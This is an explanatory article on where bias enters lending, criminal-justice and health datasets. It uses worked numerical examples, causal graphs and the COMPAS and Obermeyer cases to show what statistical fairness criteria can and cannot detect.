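# Modelling where bias enters the data: causal and system-dynamics approaches to algorithmic fairness

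## How a dataset is produced, and the terms used to judge a decision

Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether decisions based on statistical predictions treat groups of people justly. Banks use such predictions to choose borrowers, employers to sort job applications, and courts to decide whom to release before trial. Someone fits a model to records of past cases and applies it to new people, so the fairness of the decisions depends heavily on how the records were produced. People live and behave under social conditions. Institutions measure some of that behaviour, keep some cases and lose others, and then act on what they have kept. This chain is called the data-generating process. Two people can agree on every number in a dataset and still disagree about whether a decision based on it is fair, because they suspect bias at different steps. The step where someone assumes bias arises is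 called the entry point.

### From an applicant to a row of data

When a woman applies for a loan, the protected attribute, A, represents her membership of a group such as a race or a sex. Membership matters because social conditions such as schools, wages, neighbourhoods and inherited savings differ between groups. These conditions affect her ability to repay, which the lender wants to know but cannot observe. This ability is the latent trait, W, usually called creditworthiness in lending. In the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2022) warn against treating creditworthiness as a fact of nature. They argue that people constructed the concept to solve the problem of extending credit, and that nobody simply has it or lacks it.

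The lender sees the features, X, which are income, length of credit history and late payments. These measure W imperfectly. An applicant who has always paid her rent on time but never held a credit card has a thin credit file, however reliable she is. The lender uses X to reach a decision, D, which is 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal.

Whether she repays the loan, if she gets it, is the true outcome, Y*. The lender's database holds the recorded label, Y, with Y = 1 for a loan marked as repaid. Usually the two agree, but a clerk may grant one late borrower an informal extension and record a default for another in the same position. The data have label bias when such errors depend on the borrower's group. In criminal justice, the gap between the true outcome and the label is hard to avoid. Barocas and colleagues point out that nobody can directly measure who committed a crime, so the builders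 of risk models use arrests instead, and discriminatory policing then distorts the labels.

Some people never appear in the dataset. A refused applicant has no chance to repay, so the lender never learns whether she would have, and someone who expects a refusal may not apply. The selection indicator, S, equals 1 for a case that appears in the data and 0 for one that does not. Selection bias is the distortion caused when a case's appearance in the data depends on its group, features or outcome. Boston once collected pothole reports through a smartphone app, and the resulting map reflected smartphone ownership, which was higher in wealthier parts of the city.

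This process forms a feedback loop. The lender trains its next model on the features and labels of the people it approved, and each repayment or default changes the borrower's credit history for her next application. *A Systems Thinking Approach to Algorithmic Fairness* (Lam, 2024) applies the same sequence to other fields. In hiring, W is a candidate's qualifications, X is experience and education, D is the screening of a résumé, and Y is staff turnover. In education, W is merit, X is grades and test scores, D is the admission decision, and Y is graduation.

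Notation varies between papers. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) criticises the field's "wildly inconsistent terminology and notation". Y causes the most confusion. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) uses it for the true outcome and assumes that the training data contain it. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, 2018) also calls Y the true state, but notes that it may itself be biased, for instance when police are too ready to decide that members of minorities have broken their parole. Writing Y* for the true outcome and Y for the recorded one keeps the two apart.

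### Four statistical criteria

Suppose 200 people apply for loans, 100 in group 0 and 100 in group 1. For a trial period the lender approves everybody, so it has a label for every applicant and S = 1 throughout. Its records show 80 repayments in group 0 and 60 in group 1. We can't tell from these counts why the groups differ. Members of group 1 may have repaid less often because they had lower wages, or they may have repaid just as often while the clerks marked them more harshly.

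After the trial the lender writes a rule based on X and works out on paper whom it would have approved.

| | Repaid (Y = 1) | Defaulted (Y = 0) | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Group 0, approve | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Group 0, refuse | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Group 1, approve | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Group 1, refuse | 24 | 36 | 60 |

*Demographic parity* requires equal rates of approval:

P(D = 1 | A = 0) = P(D = 1 | A = 1)

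Here P means probability, and the vertical bar means "given". The approval rates are 80 percent and 40 percent, so the criterion is not met. Hardt and colleagues object that a lender can meet the criterion by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as the percentages match. They also object that it rules out perfectly accurate decisions wherever repayment rates differ between groups. A lender who knew exactly who would repay would approve 80 people in one group and 60 in the other.

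*Equalized odds* compares people whose outcomes were the same. The true-positive rate is the share of approvals among those who repaid, and the false-positive rate is the share of approvals among those who defaulted. Both must be equal across groups:

P(D = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = P(D = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for y = 1 and y = 0

The true-positive rates are 90 percent (72 of 80) for the first group and 60 percent (36 of 60) for the second. The false-positive rates are 40 percent (8 of 20) and 10 percent (4 of 40). Both rates differ between the groups, so the rule fails equalized odds. *Equal opportunity* keeps only the condition for y = 1, equal true-positive rates, and the rule fails that too. Hardt and colleagues justify this weaker criterion by arguing that people who pay back their loans should have had an equal chance of getting one. A rule that predicted every repayment and default correctly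 would satisfy both criteria.

*Calibration* turns the comparison round. Among people who received the same decision, the outcome rate must be the same in each group:

P(Y = 1 | A = 0, D = d) = P(Y = 1 | A = 1, D = d), for d = 1 and d = 0

Among applicants the lender would approve, 72 out of 80 in group 0 and 36 out of 40 in group 1 repaid, which is 90 percent in both groups. Among those it would refuse, 8 out of 20 and 24 out of 60 repaid, which is 40 percent in both, so the rule is calibrated. If the lender uses a score instead of a yes or no, the condition applies at each value of the score. Barocas and colleagues note that models trained in the ordinary way are often well calibrated, and that one should therefore expect them to reproduce the disparities in their data.

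Three of the four criteria contain Y. Anyone who reads these three as statements about who really repaid assumes that Y and Y* agree, or at least that the errors do not matter.

### The COMPAS dispute

A public dispute in 2016 showed the same pattern as the table. It concerned COMPAS, a risk score that the company Northpointe sold to American courts to estimate how likely a defendant was to reoffend. *Machine Bias*, an investigation by the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica, reported that the score made mistakes about black and white defendants at roughly the same rate but of different kinds. A companion article, *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, explains the method. The reporters obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, matched them with criminal records, and counted any score above "low" as a prediction of reoffending. A positive prediction is therefore bad for the defendant,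 unlike a loan approval. The score fell far short of equalized odds. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, 45 percent of black defendants had received a higher-risk score, against 23 percent of white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, 28 percent of black and 48 percent of white defendants had been rated low.

Northpointe replied that its score was calibrated. In ProPublica's own tables, 63 percent of black and 59 percent of white defendants with a higher-risk score went on to reoffend, which partly supports this claim. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, a rejoinder by outside researchers, blamed the charge of bias on faulty statistics and data analysis. Yet both sets of figures can be correct. In the same tables, about 51 percent of black and 39 percent of white defendants reoffended overall. Loftus and colleagues recount that when such rates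 differ, a score cannot satisfy both calibration and equalized odds except in special cases.

Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found a processing error that had inflated the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 percent. Correcting the error does not settle the dispute, because it changes the share of higher-risk defendants who reoffend but barely changes the false-positive and false-negative rates, on which the accusation rested. The label is a deeper problem, because ProPublica counted a new arrest as reoffending, much as Northpointe had done in its own validation study. The data therefore record only arrests (Y), not offences (Y*).

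### How to read a causal graph

The statistical criteria depend only on how often the values of A, D and Y occur together. Stating where bias enters requires a notation for what causes what. The geneticist Sewall Wright drew causal diagrams in the 1920s, and the computer scientist Judea Pearl later built a general theory on them. Pearl has also argued for decades that discrimination is a question about causes.

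A causal graph consists of variables and arrows from causes to their effects, and no path along the arrows may lead back to its starting point. The graph Lam uses for lending has the chain A → W → X → D → Y, plus the arrow W → Y because creditworthiness affects repayment as well as the file. Leaving out an arrow is also an assumption. Here, the lack of a direct arrow from A to Y means that, among people with the same W, group membership is assumed to give no further information about repayment. Someone who thinks that clerks mark one group more harshly would have to add that arrow.

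In A → W → X, the trait W is a *mediator*, which passes the effect of A on to X. Conditioning on a variable means looking only at cases with the same value of it. Conditioning on W here removes the association between group A and features X, because the only path between them goes through W.

In the piece X ← W → Y, the trait W is a *common cause* of X and Y. A good credit file and repayment go together because both reflect W, which makes X useful for prediction but does not mean that X causes repayment. An applicant who pays a firm to improve her credit file changes X but not her ability to repay. Here too, conditioning on W removes the association between X and Y.

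Statisticians call a variable with two causes a *collider*, and conditioning on it creates an association between those causes. Suppose that among 100 applicants half have a high income, half have a clean credit history, and the two are unrelated, so that each of the four combinations contains 25 people. The lender approves anyone who has at least one of the two. Among all applicants, half of each income group has a clean history. Among the 75 people approved, all 25 with a low income have a clean history, because the lender would otherwise have rejected them, while only half of the 50 with a high income do. An analyst who sees only approved borrowers would conclude that low earners are more careful with credit. The selection indicator S is often a collider.

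### Observing, intervening and asking what would have been

A structural causal model adds to the graph an equation and a noise term for each variable. A model with two variables is enough to separate three kinds of question. Let X be income in thousands of dollars, and let

A = V

X = 60 − 20A + U

where V is 0 or 1 with equal chances, and U, which covers everything else about a person's income, is −20, 0 or 20 with equal chances and independent of V. Incomes in group 0 are then 40, 60 or 80, and in group 1 they are 20, 40 or 60.

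*Observing.* An analyst who observes an income of 80 can be certain that the person belongs to group 0, so P(A = 0 | X = 80) = 1.

Now a government intervenes by topping up or taxing every income to exactly 80. In the model, this means replacing the second equation with X = 80. Nobody changes group, so the probability of group 0 stays at one half. Pearl writes this as P(A = 0 | do(X = 80)) = 1/2, where "do" means that X was set to 80 rather than observed to be 80.

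A decision is counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had the person's protected attribute been different. For example, an applicant from group 1 who earns 60 has a noise term of U = 20, since 60 = 60 − 20 + U. Setting A to 0 and leaving U unchanged gives the income she would have had in group 0, which is 60 + 20 = 80. Comparing her with the group 0 average of 60 would have given a different answer. If the lender requires an income of 70, it refuses her but would have approved her in group 0, so the decision violates counterfactual fairness.

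Data cannot confirm the equations that determine whether a decision is counterfactually fair. Loftus and colleagues show that different structural equations can agree on the result of every intervention and still disagree about counterfactuals. For example, the toy model can keep X = 60 + U for group 0 but use X = 40 − U for group 1. Each group's income distribution is unchanged, and every experiment gives the same result as before. But the applicant who earns 60 now has U = −20, so she would have earned 40 in group 0. The lender would have refused her either way, so the same decision now counts as counterfactually fair.

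### Feedback

If repayment improves a borrower's creditworthiness, an arrow runs from Y back to W, creating a cycle, which the rules forbid. Giving each variable a date removes the cycle, because repayment this year then affects creditworthiness next year. Another solution is to use a causal loop diagram, which allows cycles. Lam credits the diagram to Jay Forrester, who founded system dynamics at MIT in the 1950s to study how industrial firms behave over time. Each link in the diagram has a plus sign if a rise in one variable raises the next, or a minus sign if it lowers it. A loop with an even number of minus signs, or none, is *reinforcing* and amplifies any change. For example, more approvals build longer credit histories, which bring more approvals, while in a group that starts with refusals, the same loop keeps credit histories short. A loop with an odd number of minus signs is *balancing*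 and works against the change. For example, more approvals mean more debt, which leaves less money for repayments, and the weaker repayment record brings fewer approvals. Many links also act with a delay. Loans take years to run their course, so a lender who reviews a new rule after six months sees all of the approvals but very few of the defaults.

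## What statistical fairness criteria cannot detect

An auditor can test a lending rule for demographic parity, equalized odds or calibration using only eight counts, one for each combination of group (A), recorded label (Y) and decision (D). Divided by their total, these counts give the joint distribution of A, Y and D. Two lenders with the same joint distribution therefore get the same results on all three criteria, even if different processes produced their records.

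### One set of records, two worlds

The lender's trial records contain 80 repayments among 100 borrowers in group 0 and 60 among 100 in group 1. These records could be accurate, but the database would look the same if 80 people in each group had repaid and clerks had recorded 20 of the 80 repayments in group 1 as defaults.

The lender now trains a model that reproduces the labels exactly, approving everyone marked as repaid and refusing everyone else. With faulty records this could happen if a single branch made all the errors and the features in X include the branch. The results for group 1 are:

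| Group 1 | Accurate records | Faulty records |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approved, would repay | 60 | 60 |
| Refused, would default | 40 | 20 |
| Refused, would repay | 0 | 20 |

In both worlds, an auditor who compares the decisions with the recorded labels finds a true-positive rate of 100 percent and a false-positive rate of zero in each group, so the model passes equalized odds, equal opportunity and calibration. But in the world with faulty records, it refuses 20 people who would repay, all of them in group 1. Measured against the true outcome Y*, its true-positive rate there is 100 percent in group 0 and 75 percent (60 of 80) in group 1. Demographic parity does not distinguish the two worlds either, because in both the approval rate is 80 percent in group 0 and 60 percent in group 1.

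A perfect model would do worse in the same audit. Suppose that, in the world with faulty records, the lender finds a model that approves exactly the 80 people in each group who would repay. The database lists 40 people in group 1 as defaulters, and the model approves 20 of them. The auditor therefore calculates a false-positive rate of 50 percent for group 1 and zero for group 0, so the model fails equalized odds even though all its decisions are correct. More records from the same clerks would not help. The lender would need evidence from outside the database, such as borrowers' bank statements. Without it, an analyst can at most bound the effect of the faulty records by assuming a limit on how many labels are wrong.

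### Two causal stories that fit the same data

The difficulty arises even when the labels are correct. Hardt and colleagues, who proposed equalized odds, call a criterion *oblivious* if it depends only on the joint distribution of group, outcome and decision (or score). They prove that no oblivious criterion can distinguish between two causal scenarios that seem to call for different judgments. In both scenarios the labels are correct, so Y = Y*. A and Y take the values −1 and 1 to keep the formulas short.

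In what one might call the language scenario, group membership affects repayment and also determines which language an applicant speaks at home, X₁. Another feature, financial activity, X₂, is related to the group only through repayment. The graph is X₁ ← A → Y → X₂, with

P(Y = 1 | A = a) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2a))

X₂ = Y + noise

where the noise follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. About 88 percent of group 1 repay, and about 12 percent of group −1. The most accurate score is A + X₂, which gives members of group 1 a bonus for their membership. Hardt and colleagues liken this to profiling. The score X₂ on its own satisfies equalized odds, because among people with the same outcome it does not depend on the group.

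In the wealth scenario the graph is A → X₃ → Y. Groups differ in wealth, X₃, and only wealth affects the chance of repayment:

P(Y = 1 | X₃ = x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2x))

Wealth (X₃) in group a is a mixture of two normal distributions, one with mean a + 1 and weight 1 / (1 + e^(−2a)), the other with mean a − 1 and the remaining weight. Here the most accurate score is X₃, which treats equally wealthy applicants alike but fails equalized odds. To satisfy that criterion, the lender would have to use X₃ − A, which subtracts a point from everyone in group 1 and adds a point for everyone in group −1.

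The most accurate scores in the language and wealth scenarios have the same joint distribution with A and Y. In the language scenario, the score is A + X₂, which equals A + Y + noise. Within group a, it is therefore centred on a + 1 for people who repay and a − 1 for people who default, and the share who repay is 1 / (1 + e^(−2a)). Wealth has the same distribution within each group in the wealth scenario. The chance of repayment at a given score is also the same in both scenarios. In the language scenario, the odds of repayment in group a are e^(2a) before the lender looks at X₂, and the value of X₂ multiplies them by e^(2X₂). The resulting odds are e^(2(a + X₂)), or e raised to twice the score, as in the wealth scenario.

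Any oblivious criterion must therefore produce the same result for a score that includes a bonus for group membership as for one that simply measures wealth. The most accurate score is calibrated in both scenarios and fails equalized odds in both. Access to the features would help an auditor little, because all three columns would show only that X₃ = X₁ + X₂, which fits either graph. Judging people by wealth may also be unfair if past discrimination explains who is wealthy, but the joint distribution cannot confirm that explanation either, because it concerns how X₃ came about. The Berkeley graduate admissions figures are a well-known real case in which people have drawn opposite causal conclusions from the same data.

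### Why the criteria conflict

Even someone who trusts the labels usually cannot satisfy every criterion at once, for arithmetic reasons. In a group of N people, the base rate p is the share with Y = 1, which here means reoffending, as in the COMPAS dispute. FPR is the false-positive rate, and FNR, the false-negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the model misses. Precision is the share of positive predictions that are correct.

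The model produces Np(1 − FNR) true positives and N(1 − p)FPR false positives. Precision fixes the ratio between them: for every true positive there are (1 − precision) / precision false positives. Solving for the false-positive rate gives

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision × (1 − FNR)

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) uses this identity to explain the COMPAS figures. If two groups have the same precision and the same false-negative rate but different base rates, their false-positive rates must differ, unless the model makes no false positives. Suppose precision is 0.6 and the false-negative rate is 0.4 in two groups of 100 people, with base rates of 0.5 and 0.3. In the first group, 50 people reoffend and the model correctly flags 30 of them. Since precision is 0.6, it must also wrongly flag 20 of the 50 people who do not reoffend, a false-positive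 rate of 0.40. In the second group, 30 people reoffend. The model correctly flags 18 of them and wrongly flags 12 of the 70 people who do not reoffend, a false-positive rate of 0.17.

Changing the cut-off only moves the disparity from one measure to another. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) works through a calibrated score with the same two base rates. At a common cut-off of 0.50, precision is fairly close (73.1 and 68.5 percent), but the false-positive rates are 26.7 and 9.3 percent and the false-negative rates are 28.2 and 52.6 percent. Lowering the cut-off to 0.30 for the group with the lower base rate brings both of its error rates to about 27 percent, roughly level with the other group. By the identity, its precision then falls to about 54 percent. For COMPAS, Chouldechova calculated that equalizing false-positive rates while holding precision at 59 percent for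 both races would require the score to miss about 70 percent of black defendants who reoffended. ProPublica had found that it missed 28 percent.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a parallel result for scores between 0 and 1. They require calibration in a strict sense: of the people with a score of 0.3, 30 percent must have Y = 1 in each group. They also require that people with Y = 1 have the same average score in both groups, s₁, and that people with Y = 0 have the same average score in both groups, s₀. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so (1 − p)s₀ + ps₁ = p, which rearranges to

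s₀ = p / (1 − p) × (1 − s₁)

The values of s₀ and s₁ must be the same for both groups, but p / (1 − p) differs between them. This is possible only if s₀ = 0 and s₁ = 1, which means perfect prediction, whether by software or a human judge. A score that approximately meets all three conditions still needs nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect predictions.

Kleinberg and colleagues point out that their theorem assumes nothing about the process that generated the labels. The theorem is therefore very general, but the base rates it uses are those in the records. The arrests in the COMPAS data miss many offences. According to FBI figures that Chouldechova cites, American police solved 46 percent of violent crimes and 19.4 percent of property crimes, so some people recorded as not reoffending had reoffended without being caught. If the chance of being caught differs between groups, so does the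 error in the base rates. The lender with faulty records is an extreme case. In both groups 80 percent of borrowers repay, but the lender's database shows base rates of 80 and 60 percent, which seem to force a trade-off. Measured against Y*, even an imperfect model could meet every criterion.

### What a performance gap means

Auditors also compare general performance measures, such as accuracy, and often treat any gap between groups as a sign of unfairness. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, argue that the meaning of a gap depends on how the groups differ in the data-generating process. They analyse the best possible model, which returns the true probability of Y given its inputs, so that poor training cannot explain the gap. Their four basic settings are below. A group-blind model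 uses the features X but not the group A.

| Setting | What differs between the groups | Values in the simulation | What accounts for the gap in a group-blind model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Covariate shift | The features, but not what they imply about Y | Mean of X is −2 in one group and 0 in the other | X |
| Outcome shift | What the features imply about Y | A rise in X makes Y = 1 likelier in one group and less likely in the other | Neither X nor Y |
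| Label shift | The base rate | 50 percent in one group and 10 percent in the other | Y |
| Presentation shift | How Y shows up in the features | Y = 1 goes with lower X in one group and higher X in the other | Neither X nor Y |

The best possible model does not have to perform equally well in both groups in any of these settings. It is guaranteed to satisfy equalized odds only under label shift, and only if it is group-blind. It is guaranteed to be calibrated in every setting if it uses group membership, but only under covariate shift if it is group-blind.

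To check these results, Pfohl and colleagues simulated 70,000 people per setting, each with one feature, X, and a label, Y, and each belonging to one of two groups. They trained tree-based models on 50,000 people and tested them on the other 20,000. They then reweighted the whole test population to match one group's distribution of X, or of Y, to see whether the performance gap disappeared. Reweighting by X removed the gap for group-blind models only under covariate shift, or where the two groups' features barely overlapped. Reweighting by Y removed it only under label shift.

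If reweighting a lender's applicants by X removes the gap, one group may contain more applicants with middling credit files, whose repayment is hard to predict, and better features would help. Under outcome shift, however, the same file predicts different repayment rates in different groups, so a group-blind model mispredicts repayment for at least one group.

A further experiment added selection bias by training models on a selected sample and testing them on the full population. When selection depended only on X, models that used group membership stayed calibrated. When selection kept 80 percent of the people with Y = 1 and 40 percent of the others, the scores were wrong, but a given score still implied the same outcome rate in both groups. When selection depended on group and outcome together, keeping half of the people with Y = 1 in one group and a quarter in the other, the same score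 implied different outcome rates in the two groups. An audit of the selected sample could not have detected this difference, because the models fitted that sample well.

Since the researchers generated the data from their own graphs, the agreement with theory mainly shows that the method works on samples of realistic size. On California census data, where nobody knows the true graph, recorded features explained much of the performance gap between racial and ethnic groups when the model predicted whether income exceeded $50,000, but generally not when it predicted enrolment in public health insurance. Pfohl and colleagues also warn that reweighting can hide a model's faults, because under covariate shift even a badly fitted group-blind model shows no gap after reweighting by X.

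### Does fairness require any of the criteria?

If the criteria conflict, fairness may not require all of them. The philosopher Brian Hedden (2021) argues in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* that it requires at most one. He imagines a case where the predictions plainly treat no one unfairly because of their group. Each person receives a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and a random draw then assigns them to one of two groups, room A or room B. The predictor uses the label as a risk score and predicts heads whenever it is above 0.5. The rooms play no part in the prediction, and no other method could predict better.

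Suppose that room A has 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125, while room B has 10 people with 0.6 and 10 with 0.4. If the coins land as expected, each room has 10 heads and 10 tails, so the base rates are equal. The false-positive rate is 3 in 10 in room A and 4 in 10 in room B. The false-negative rates are 1 in 10 and 4 in 10, and precision is 75 and 60 percent. The predictor forecasts heads for 12 people in room A and 10 in room B, which violates demographic parity. Of the eleven criteria that Hedden collects, only calibration of the risk score is met, because a coin labelled 0.6 has the same chance of heads in either room. Hedden concludes that the other ten cannot be necessary conditions of fairness.

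A group's error rates depend on its mix of clear cases and close calls. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) finds this dependence in criminal justice. Suppose police start arresting many low-risk members of one group for minor offences, and the court releases them all. The number of people the court detains needlessly stays the same, but the number who do not reoffend goes up, so the group's false-positive rate falls even though the court treats nobody better.

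Hedden grants that rooms are not like races. A room has no history of oppression and does not influence anyone's coin. The rooms must also be small for a gap like this one to be likely to arise by chance, because a random draw would make two large rooms nearly identical. The COMPAS data cover thousands of defendants, so the gap of 45 to 23 percent in false-positive rates must have some cause other than chance, and the coin example gives no reason to think that cause is innocent.

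*People are not coins* (Hertweck 2023), which summarises a paper written with Viganò, Heitz and Loi, objects to the comparison with coins because morally distinct kinds of prediction call for different fairness constraints. A coin's label states that coin's own chance of landing heads, whereas a credit model judges one person from the behaviour of others. Hertweck and her co-authors hold that error-rate criteria apply only to the second kind of prediction. Fleisher, in *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence*, answers that the example is easily repaired by supposing that the coins come from factory runs and that their labels are estimated from how earlier coins in the same run landed. This answer seems right, so the objection does not successfully defend the criteria as strict requirements.

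Fleisher's own proposal is a stronger challenge to Hedden, because it also rejects calibration as a requirement. A city might, for example, have to decide which houses to clear of lead paint. Missing a house could poison children and the work is cheap, so the city gives every house the maximum score. Black homeowners are more likely to have lead paint, so the same score implies different risks for different groups. The score is therefore not calibrated, but nobody has grounds for complaint. Conversely, Fleisher cites the philosopher Benjamin Eva's example of a bank that scores applicants only by postcode in order to exclude black applicants. The score is still calibrated if black and white residents of the same postcode default equally often.

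Fleisher treats meeting or failing a criterion as only evidence about fairness, which other facts can outweigh or cancel. An evaluator should first ask what the relevant moral principles demand and what is known about the causes, then work out what results a fair system would produce and compare them with the actual results. If repayment rates differ between groups and a lender has good reason to expect a calibrated score, unequal false-positive rates follow from the arithmetic and add no evidence of bias. The criteria remain useful on this view, but only to someone who already has a causal account of the situation.

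It also explains why forcing a model to meet a criterion can be pointless. Drawing on Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, Fleisher notes that one could equalize COMPAS's false-positive rates by raising white defendants' risk scores. More white defendants would then be wrongly rated high risk, and no black defendant would be better off.

### What an audit can do without a causal story

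The criteria remain useful because anyone who has the decisions and the recorded outcomes can calculate them. Hardt and colleagues point out that companies often keep both the scoring formula and the training data secret, which rules out any other kind of test. ProPublica's reporters needed only scores and criminal records to calculate error rates, and people can agree on those rates even if they disagree about why reoffending rates differ.

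Lenders can also use the criteria to estimate what a policy would cost. Hardt and colleagues used data on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003 and assumed that a loan is profitable if the borrower has at least an 82 percent chance of not defaulting. Equal opportunity preserved 92.8 percent of the maximum profit, equalized odds 80.2 percent and demographic parity 69.8 percent. These estimates require accurate records of default, but no theory of why default rates differ between races.

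Hardt and colleagues recommend using statistical criteria to find concerns that need further scrutiny, and say that neither passing nor failing proves anything about fairness. Narayanan (2026), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, is more sceptical, arguing that an algorithm's statistical properties have "at best a nebulous relationship" with what happens to people, which depends on the organisation using the algorithm. A single figure can mislead even as a warning sign. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, shows that when auditors divide people by race, sex and age at once, the groups become so small that chance alone often produces apparent violations. Ferrara proposes a statistical test that adapts to group size and identifies groups too small to support any conclusion.

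## Where bias enters the data and what it does to a trained model

The lender's recorded repayment rates of 80 and 60 percent could reflect a real difference or harsh clerks, and no single correction suits both cases. The entry points below follow the order in which data is generated, from the conditions people live under to the outcomes that go unobserved when an applicant is refused. Real datasets usually contain bias from several of these points.

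### Unequal conditions

Bias can arise before anyone measures anything. Worse schools, wages or medical care may leave one group with a lower latent trait. The graph is A → W, with W → X and W → Y* as before, and the simplest equation is

W = U − bA

where U stands for everything else that affects a person and b is the average disadvantage of group 1. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, uses an equation of this form in a program that generates data with known biases, and calls this one historical bias.

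Features and labels are accurate here, and the groups differ in both because they differ in W. A model trained on such data predicts well and passes on the disadvantage. *The long road to fairer algorithms* (Kusner and Loftus, 2020) gives the example of employers who discriminate against disabled people and so make it harder for them to repay a loan. Equal opportunity does not measure that unfairness because it compares only people who did repay.

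*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) documents a gap of this kind in the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The Black patients were younger on average (48.6 against 51.3 years) but had more active chronic illnesses (1.90 against 1.20). Their average HbA1c, a laboratory measure of long-term blood sugar, was also higher (6.4 against 5.9 percent), so careless record-keeping is unlikely to explain the gap. The figures do not show what made these patients sicker, and calling the gap a bias assumes that fairer conditions would have narrowed it. An accurate model would direct more help to the group with worse conditions if it were used to allocate extra care, but fewer loans to that group if it were used in lending.

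### Errors in the features

In the next case the groups have the same latent trait, but the record understates it in group 1. The graph is A → X ← W → Y*, and the equation is

X = W − bA + U

Baumann calls this measurement bias. Speeding tickets are an example, but with the error in the opposite direction, because they overstate bad driving where police are strict. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) cites a study that used mobile phone movement to measure how much people really speed. Ticketing still varied between neighbourhoods after the researchers adjusted for actual speeding. An insurer who relied on tickets alone would overestimate the risk of drivers from strictly policed areas, and would need something like the phone data to detect the error.

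If admission test scores average 100 points lower in group 1, the group may have less ability on average, or the test may understate its ability. Later outcomes can show which explanation is right, if those outcomes are trustworthy. Suppose that ability and luck both follow bell curves, and that ability accounts for 80 percent of the variance in scores within each group. Because scores partly reflect luck, the best estimate of a person's ability, after correcting for any bias in the test, lies a fifth of the way from her score to her group's average. If group 1 really has 100 points less ability on average, its members have on average 20 points less ability than people in group 0 with the same score, and should do slightly worse at university. If the test instead understates group 1's ability by 100 points, they have on average 80 points more ability than people in group 0 with the same score,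 and should do much better.

Baumann simulated both cases, training a model on each and increasing b step by step. When the gap in ability was real, admissions differed between the groups on every group criterion. Removing group membership, the protected attribute, from the model's inputs changed nothing because the scores already reflected the gap, and forcing equal admission rates reduced accuracy. When the test was at fault, the ordinary model used group membership to correct the scores, and it treated the groups equally while losing only a little accuracy. Without group membership, the model could not make that correction and became less accurate and unfair on every criterion.

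### Errors in the label

Label bias has the graph W → Y* → Y ← A. If recorders miss some good outcomes in group 1, its size is

P(Y = 0 | Y* = 1, A = 1) = f

The hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied had a problem of this type in addition to the real gap in health. It used commercial software to choose patients for a programme that gives people with complex needs extra nurses and appointments. Patients above the 97th percentile of the risk score qualified automatically, and doctors considered those above the 55th. The risk score was based on the predicted cost of a patient's care, on the assumption that sicker people cost more to treat. But Black patients had less access to care, so hospitals and insurers spent less on them than on equally sick white patients.

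Comparing average costs would not have exposed this, because Black patients in Obermeyer and colleagues' sample cost more on average, at $8,442 a year against $7,540 for white patients. Black patients' costs were 12 percent higher, but they had 58 percent more chronic illnesses. They also made fewer outpatient visits and nearly twice as many emergency visits, which fits the explanation of poor access. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. According to Obermeyer and colleagues, removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

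A 2025 follow-up, *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, compared possible labels using a measure of how readily a model learns from each group's data. Among high-risk patients, the measure differed between Black and white patients by 0.47 when the label was total cost. When the label was the number of active chronic conditions, the difference in this group was not statistically significant, but significant differences remained among lower-risk patients.

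Health systems can at least count diagnoses, but courts have no comparable substitute for arrests. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) compared how often violent offences by Black and white offenders led to arrest, using police incident records from 16 American states between 2007 and 2016. The size and direction of the racial difference depended on the characteristics of the crime, and arrest rates varied widely between places. A court therefore cannot correct the label by multiplying one group's arrests by a fixed factor. The records also cover only crimes known to the police.

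Baumann's program includes a lending version of this problem. In one world, women really do repay less often because of structural discrimination. In the other, bank staff give men more time to pay, so the records overstate men's repayment relative to women's. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025), which reuses the program, notes that its equations for these two kinds of label bias are mathematically equivalent. The worlds differ in which label counts as true. When women really did repay less often, enforcing equal approval rates reduced accuracy. When the gap came from the staff's leniency, equal approval rates removed the harm, while equal opportunity and the other criteria that use Y failed because they balanced errors measured against a faulty label. Equal approval rates worked so well partly because the program lowers everyone's repayment score in group 1 by the same average amount. Baumann warns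 that they would work less well if the error also depended on other factors.

### Why an accurate feature can make predictions worse

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show that adding a feature to a model can do harm when the label is biased, even if the feature contains no errors. Model builders often include every feature they have because they assume a useless one is harmless.

Suppose two people were each arrested three times last year. Police catch half of all minor offences in the first person's neighbourhood and a quarter in the second's, so the first probably committed six offences and the second twelve. If everyone's offending moves halfway back towards an average of eight the following year, the first person commits seven offences and the second ten, which leads to about 3.5 and 2.5 arrests. A model that includes the neighbourhood correctly predicts more arrests for the first person.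 A judge who reads that prediction as a risk of offending will detain the less active offender. A model that uses only past arrests gives both people the same score.

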